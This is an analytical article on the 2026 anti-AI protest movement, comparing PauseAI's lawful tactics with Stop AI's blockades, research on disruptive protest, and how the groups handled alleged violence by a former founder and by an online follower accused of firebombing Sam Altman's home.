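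On November 23, Elliot Callender, 22, started another hunger strike outside Anthropic. He said he would stop if any one of eight conditions were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One was that Anthropic put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Another was that it halt all AI development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. He would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days. Callender was still fasting on December 2, his tenth day, when Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) described a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures.

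Most people who protested in 2026 did something less drastic. Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns for ordinary people to have a say in how AI is used, hosted the February march in London. Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for mass arrests, helped launch the group, so even activists with a history of civil disobedience sometimes choose a march. Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July.

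The campaign group Irreplaceable also called a nationwide walkout for October 20. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. In August, students occupied OpenAI's Washington office, and police removed 13 of them after two hours, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

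### Access and attention

The argument for staying lawful is largely that it makes others more willing to work with the movement. Elmore describes her approach as "democratic change through democratic means", and her group both demonstrates on Capitol Hill and meets with members of Congress. Legislators, unions and churches take less risk in meeting a group whose members don't get arrested.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers on the dangers of superintelligence, said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about these issues and are often very concerned once they do. If that is right, meeting with lawmakers can inform them of the dangers in a way that a blockade can't.

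Supporters of lawful protest can also point to the campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race. In 1980, activists put a freeze proposal on the ballot in three Massachusetts state senate districts, and it won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Two years later, about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) credits a simple demand and a deliberate effort to attract support from both parties, and recommends the same approach for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze itself, so the campaign is better evidence that lawful protest can build a broad coalition than that it can achieve the coalition's demands.

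Stop AI's case for civil disobedience starts from the difficulty of getting noticed. Its blockades led to a trial, and the defence served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025, which made national news. Protesters who accept jail also show that they mean what they say, which makes a warning about human extinction sound more serious. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences".

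The attention was patchy, though. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to attend Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and about 20 members came. Coverage spread abroad once she went to jail, nearly 18 months after the blockade. Wasow found that peaceful protests get the most sympathetic coverage when police attack them. This may explain why the blockade itself drew so little, since officers offered the protesters the sidewalk and then wrote citations.

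A blockade could also frighten off the employees the movement hopes to win over. Coxon's appearance at the November rally shows this doesn't always happen, but he had already resigned. Engineers who had to step around the protesters to get to work may have been put off.

### Research on disruptive tactics

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff expanded their earlier work on extreme tactics into six experiments. Extreme tactics, which again included blocking roads as well as vandalism, reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. People's earlier views on the issue made little difference.

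These findings count against blockades, but they may overstate the damage done by Stop AI's. A highway blockade delays thousands of uninvolved people, while blocking an office door mainly affects the company that the protesters accuse. The experiments also ensured that every participant heard about the protest, whereas a real peaceful march may reach almost nobody.

Reaching more people gains a movement supporters only if it wins over more of them than it puts off. Suppose 10,000 people hear about a march and it wins over 2% of them, a gain of 200 supporters. If 200,000 people hear about a blockade that wins over 2% and puts off 3%, the movement has a net loss of 2,000 supporters. To justify its blockades, Stop AI has to believe either that they persuade more people than they alienate or that getting the issue onto the agenda is worth some unpopularity.

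Disruption can also affect support for other groups in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, and the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

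PauseAI and Stop AI differ more in tactics than in demands, so PauseAI might gain from blockades that it refuses to join. But the radical tactics in those experiments included property destruction and violence, and a sit-in may contrast less with lawful protest. The results also don't justify tolerating violence, because the experiments measured only how people rated a moderate group just after reading about it. They didn't measure injuries, police crackdowns or the effects of violence on the group that commits it.

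Polling from Britain covers tactics closer to Stop AI's. In November 2022, supporters of Just Stop Oil, a climate group, climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same group of about 1,400 people before and after, and published the results in 2024 as *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

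The rise of 2.6 points is small, and the researchers had no comparison group of people who had missed the news. A United Nations climate summit was under way in the same month and could have raised support for environmental groups by itself. Just Stop Oil itself stayed unpopular, and nearly two-thirds of Britons viewed it unfavourably in YouGov's polling the next year.

These studies compare disruptive or destructive protest with milder protest, whether or not anyone breaks a law, so they can't show how much PauseAI's legal clause is worth. They do suggest that a group that blocks doors will probably become less popular, and that any benefit may go to more moderate groups in the movement. That favours separate organisations for lawful protest and civil disobedience over one that does both, provided the public can tell them apart. The public might not be able to distinguish PauseAI from Stop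 AI, which Fortune introduced as two groups with similar names.

### Four actions under two rules

The practical difference between the two groups is narrower than their split might suggest.

| Action | PauseAI's code | Stop AI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted march | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hunger strike on a public pavement | Not mentioned, but allowed if lawful | Allowed |
| Blocked office door | Forbidden as law-breaking | Allowed as civil disobedience |
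| Broken window | Forbidden as violence and as law-breaking | Forbidden if violence includes damage to property |

A march is the easy case for nonviolent discipline. The main risk is that someone in the crowd breaks the rule against violence. Stop AI joined a local "Stop the AI Race" protest in March 2026, in addition to its own actions.

A hunger strike is harder to classify. It can be legal and need not obstruct anyone, so it can meet PauseAI's rules on legality and nonviolence. It may still fail the group's test of not looking crazy, and it endangers the striker's health. Callender set his own medical limits. An organisation that sponsored a strike would have to decide whether to set those limits for the striker and who could end the strike.

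PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about whether protesters may block a door. Under PauseAI's code, the protesters on February 22, 2025 committed an offence when they chained a door on private property, before the police arrived. Under Stop AI's approach, refusing to move was the purpose of the action. Both groups would have had to treat it as violence if a protester had shoved an employee trying to get past.

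Whether breaking a window counts as violence depends on the definition. By Wasow's standard, it is protester-initiated violence even if the building is empty, but some climate activists count careful damage to property as nonviolent. Stop AI has taken advice from members of Extinction Rebellion, two of whom sprayed chalk on the windows of Meta's New York office in 2025. Chalk washes off, but a member who has seen it accepted as nonviolent may wonder whether paint is acceptable too, and then whether breaking the window is. A rule that explicitly addresses property damage settles the question before a protest begins.

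## Enforcing the rule when a member or follower turns to violence

Even a clear rule depends on people keeping it when they are angry or frightened. Movements have plenty of advice on how to help them. In 1973 Gene Sharp, an influential theorist of nonviolent action, made at least 18 suggestions, such as posting marshals at demonstrations and having participants sign a code of conduct. Some of his advice conflicts. He told leaders who feared violence to call off the campaign, but also to hold more nonviolent actions to give people an outlet for their anger.

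*Making or Breaking Nonviolent Discipline in Civil Resistance Movements* (Pinckney, 2016) tests some of this advice using a catalogue of nearly 18,000 actions in 14 countries from 1991 to 2012. Each day of a strike or protest counts as a separate action. The main tests exclude democracies and campaigns that were mainly violent, which leaves fewer than 6,000 actions. The campaigns used no violence in about 86% of these.

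He starts from a model of one person's choice. Someone at a protest stays nonviolent if:

B(n) − p(n)R(n) + p(n)S(n) > B(v) − p(v)R(v) + p(v)S(v)

The left side is the value to that person of acting nonviolently (n), and the right side is the value of violence (v). B is how much the person favours each way of acting. R is how harshly the government would respond, and S is the reward from the movement, which is negative if the movement would punish the act. Each p is the chance of facing those responses.

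Suppose a man rates violence at 6 and nonviolence at 4, and expects no consequences for nonviolence. If he thinks violence carries a 50% chance of both a prison term, which he rates at −6, and expulsion, which he rates at −2, then violence is worth 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 to him, and he stays nonviolent. If he stops caring about prison and expulsion, violence is worth 6 to him again, and he turns violent.

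Pinckney then estimated how several conditions changed the likelihood that an action stayed nonviolent:

| Condition | Change in likelihood |
|---|---|
| Government repressed all of the last 25 nonviolent actions, rather than none | Down 19% (from 98% to 79%) |
| Highest observed rate of recent concessions, rather than none | Down almost 40% |
| Hierarchical leadership | Down 35% |
| More internal disagreement | Up 28% |
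| Goal of regime change or secession | Down 22% |

Pinckney's result on hierarchy contradicts the common advice that discipline needs clear central leadership. Wendy Pearlman, who studied the Palestinian national movement, had argued that only a cohesive movement can coordinate restraint, because splinter groups compete for recruits by escalating. Pinckney suggests that members who have a say in decisions feel more responsible for keeping the rules. The disagreement in his data was mostly open argument about policy, so the finding is not a reason to encourage infighting.

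He also compared the revolutions in Serbia (2000), Georgia (2003) and Kyrgyzstan (2005). Georgia's leaders consistently demanded nonviolence, and their movement was the most disciplined of the three. Kyrgyzstan's leaders had only limited training and planned to fight if the government attacked. They let violence go unpunished and sometimes encouraged it, whereas Serbian leaders at least condemned protesters who went too far. Violence also tended to break out where protesters tried to seize and hold buildings. This suggests a risk for groups that block doors, although the larger dataset showed no clear link between confrontational tactics and violence.

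The evidence for training and sanctions therefore comes mainly from three cases, and Pinckney did not test marshals. Researchers have been slow to fill these gaps, and Mitchell (2023) still called the subject crucial yet overlooked in a doctoral thesis.

PauseAI US already follows some of the traditional advice. Its volunteers sign a commitment to stay nonviolent and obey the law, and organisers turn away signs with images, such as blood, that could suggest violence. But the two most serious cases in the movement so far happened away from any protest, so marshals could not have helped.

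### A member: Sam Kirchner

In late 2025 Stop AI was a very small group under strain. Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, faced trial with three others over the blockades. On October 28 members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who had joined only that year. Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner's warnings of extinction, and later said he thought the change had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared".

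Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn say a planning meeting on November 16 broke down when Kirchner objected to the wording of material for a demonstration. According to Hall, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Hall went to hospital to be checked for concussion. He says Kirchner apologised the next morning but told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." These are allegations, and Kirchner disappeared within days.

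Withholding the money may have been the most useful decision anyone made that week. Hall said Kirchner's demeanour made him worry about what the money would pay for. If Kirchner had controlled the account, nobody could have stopped him from spending it, so even a tiny group has good reason to require two people to approve payments.

Members of Stop AI then met Kirchner, and the group says he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. The group expelled him instead of suspending him and setting conditions for his return. A group that promises nonviolence could hardly have kept an organiser who had allegedly beaten its leader and given up on that promise. But expulsion also cuts a person off from the people most likely to notice that he is getting worse. Stop AI reduced that risk by staying in contact with him until the evening of November 20.

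Deciding whom to warn was harder. Members called the San Francisco police on November 17 but say nothing came of it, and for the next few days they handled the matter privately. Stop AI says it did not believe then that Kirchner posed an immediate threat or had a weapon.

On November 21, shortly before 4 a.m., Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he then missed a court hearing, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked, with his laptop and phone still inside. They contacted the police again and warned the major AI companies. That day, callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people", according to Fortune. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors and to take off their badges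 when they left.

Stop AI probably should have warned the companies on November 17. By then it knew of an alleged assault, a demand for money and a statement rejecting nonviolence, which together were more worrying than any one alone. A false alarm could have labelled a distressed man a would-be killer and perhaps pushed him further. But a confidential call to a company's security team carries less of that risk than a public post, and lets the team quietly take precautions.

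Stop AI named Kirchner publicly on November 22 rather than leaving that to the police. Naming him alerted anyone he might approach, and the group feared that he was also a danger to himself. In its statement, the group wrote "We care about you" and told him that, as far as it knew, he had not yet done anything irreversible. That gave him a reason to get in touch, though it also seemed to play down the alleged assault. The statement ended with a campaign slogan, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win," which was badly out of place in a warning to people who feared that someone might be coming to kill them.

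PauseAI US condemned the reported threat in its own statement and stressed that Stop AI was a separate organisation. It also disclosed that it had held a protest with Kirchner's earlier group, No AGI, in February 2024. The disclosure was sensible, since reporters could easily have found the connection and presented it as a secret.

Police were still searching for Kirchner in early December and warned that he could be armed and dangerous. Friends thought he might be camping, because he had taken his bicycle. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, when Fortune reported on the group.

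Stop AI had already parted with its other founder, Guido Reichstadter, amid the internal disputes that UnHerd reported. It is unclear what those disputes were about, so his removal can't be counted as enforcement of the group's rule against violence.

An earlier incident suggests that Stop AI was lax about violent language. According to Techdirt, Reichstadter wrote in September 2024 that if people took precautions against AI developers in proportion to the danger, many of them "would have a bullet put through their head". Stop AI has said that it does not allow even jokes about violence, yet Reichstadter remained one of its main organisers for most of another year. Newer members have little reason to take a rule seriously if founders can break it without consequence.

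By April 2026 Stop AI had five co-leaders. Pinckney's findings give some reason to think that sharing power will help the group maintain discipline, although the campaigns he studied were much larger and opposed governments. Stop AI's experience also shows that arguments over strategy can end badly.

### A follower: Daniel Moreno-Gama

Unlike Kirchner, whom everyone in Stop AI knew, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, was nearly a stranger to both groups. Prosecutors allege that at about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, he threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, they say, he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026)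 reports that police found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document about "our impending extinction".

California charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added explosives and firearms charges.

He pleaded not guilty in the state case. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and were considering whether she had helped him. At a July 8 hearing, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for August 19. The defendant's lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for mental health diversion, but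 the defence was not seeking it at that point, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Both groups had come across him online. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined the group's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and gave him a warning. PauseAI says he held no role and attended no events. Fortune quotes a message he posted there on December 3, 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also joined Stop AI's forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it answered with a firm "yes" and that he then stopped using the forum, several months before the attack.

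A vetted forum might have kept him out. PauseAI US told Fortune that its own organising channels are separate from the public server and that he never got further in its onboarding. But vetting everyone would also keep out the curious newcomers PauseAI wants to attract, and anyone organisers turn away can still read about AI elsewhere. The better arrangement is probably an open forum for discussion and a vetted one for planning protests, which is close to what the groups already had.

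Moderators also have to choose between a warning and a ban, often on thin evidence. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, one of whom is planning violence. Even if moderators catch that person and wrongly flag only 1% of the others, they will have flagged about 101 people, 100 of them harmless. Banning or reporting them all would be unfair and would teach people to hide what they think, and reporting them would also swamp the police.

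A warning for one ambiguous message was therefore reasonable. Stop AI's answer was clear too, but a question like Moreno-Gama's deserved a follow-up, because a forum rule can stop someone from talking about violence without making him less likely to commit it. A moderator could have asked him privately why he wanted to know and whether he was all right.

His contacts with the two groups also look more worrying together than separately. PauseAI US does not work with Stop AI, for good reasons, but the two groups' moderators could still share safety concerns. They would need to limit these reports to behaviour that suggests a danger to someone, to avoid creating a blacklist of awkward members.

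After the attack, PauseAI banned him, and Discord later banned him from the whole platform. One of PauseAI's moderators began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but others stopped the deletion once they realised the messages could matter to an investigation. Deleting them might have destroyed evidence and would have looked like a cover-up. Moderators should instead close the account, hide the messages from other users and save a dated copy of everything, including their own warnings.

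PauseAI condemned the attack, wished Altman and his family safety, and set out its contact with the suspect in detail. It volunteered the embarrassing fact about the deletion, which makes the rest of its account easier to believe. In the same statement, it called the attempt to use the attack against the wider movement "as opportunistic as it is wrong". That complaint may be fair, but PauseAI could have made it later, because it moved attention from the people attacked to the group's own reputation.

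Earlier research suggests that an attack like this would reduce support for the movement. The loss is hard to measure because a comparison of polls from before and after April 10 would also reflect other news, such as the New Yorker's long investigation of Altman, published only days earlier. Pollsters could get a more reliable estimate by reminding a random half of respondents about the attack before asking everyone about AI policy, although this would measure the effect of the reminder and not the full effect of the news.

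### Do warnings of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of both groups, wrote the Techdirt article after Kirchner disappeared. She argues that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise vulnerable people even if nobody calls for violence, because almost any action can look like a small sacrifice if everyone is about to die. She repeated the argument to Fortune after the attack on Altman's home and said the warning signs "were there all along".

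Pinckney's model helps explain how this could happen. Believing that a company will soon kill everyone makes stopping it seem more valuable and makes punishment matter less. In an October 2024 podcast about going to jail to stop AI, Kirchner said that if people were going to be dead soon, "your criminal record doesn't matter". He was explaining why he was willing to be arrested for civil disobedience, but the same reasoning removes a deterrent to violence. In a remark about Kirchner's case quoted by Futurism, the philosopher Émile Torres said that even people committed to nonviolence may start to think that "any measure might be justifiable".

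PauseAI answers that people who are already afraid will look for something to do, and that organised protest gives them a peaceful option. Without it, the group says, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, told Fortune that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

The two cases don't settle the matter. Many people have heard predictions of extinction and very few have been accused of violence, so the predictions can't be a sufficient cause. They could still raise the risk for a few people, particularly those already unwell. Kirchner had access to organised protest for years and still allegedly gave up on nonviolence. Moreno-Gama had found two organisations that offered peaceful options, but by PauseAI's account he took part in none of its activities. Anyone whom protest steered away from violence,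 however, would not appear in the news. A proper test would have to compare frightened people who joined a group with similar frightened people who did not.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in Fortune against lumping groups that want regulation or a pause together with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can increase resentment. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody addressed the harm new machines did to their livelihoods.

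Lubrano is right about the difference in aims, but Weiss-Blatt's argument is about the effect on listeners, and a group with peaceful aims can still have a bad effect on some of them. The companies' leaders have also warned of catastrophe, so protesters are not the only source of the fear. People also need to hear about the danger if it is real.

Organisers can choose how they describe the people who work at AI companies. To say that a technology might kill everyone is to make a claim about risk. Stop AI went further when it described its blockades as an attempt to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder" of everyone on Earth. That language casts particular employees as killers and makes violence against them sound like self-defence. The movement would lose little by dropping it, since the argument for a pause doesn't depend on it.

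### Putting the procedure in writing

PauseAI has written rules for some of these decisions. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids threats in all PauseAI spaces and lists responses ranging from an informal reminder to suspension, a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. Under its *Safeguarding Protocol*, anyone who sees immediate danger should call emergency services before contacting the group. Less urgent concerns go to a designated safeguarding contact, who decides whether to involve the police. Witnesses should write down what they saw or heard, in the person's own words where possible, and should not investigate it themselves.

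The protocol mostly concerns people who might be harmed within the community, such as minors or victims of harassment. Its list of warning signs includes distress and sudden changes in behaviour, but not talk of attacking outsiders. An organiser could add a few signs that require a call to the police, such as a specific threat, an attempt to get a weapon, or an assault by someone who has rejected nonviolence. A vaguer remark would call for a private conversation and a note on file.

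PauseAI tells chapter leaders to delete their own copies of a report once they have sent it to a secure system. This protects the privacy of people who report abuse, but it is safe only if someone has checked that the secure copy is complete. If a report concerns a possible crime, the group should keep the original messages until investigators or a lawyer say they can be deleted.

Kirchner's case also raises the problem of a leader who becomes dangerous. Members may hesitate to report a founder, especially to his friends. The protocol provides for an outside contact for complaints about senior leadership, but lists the contact's name as "to be confirmed".
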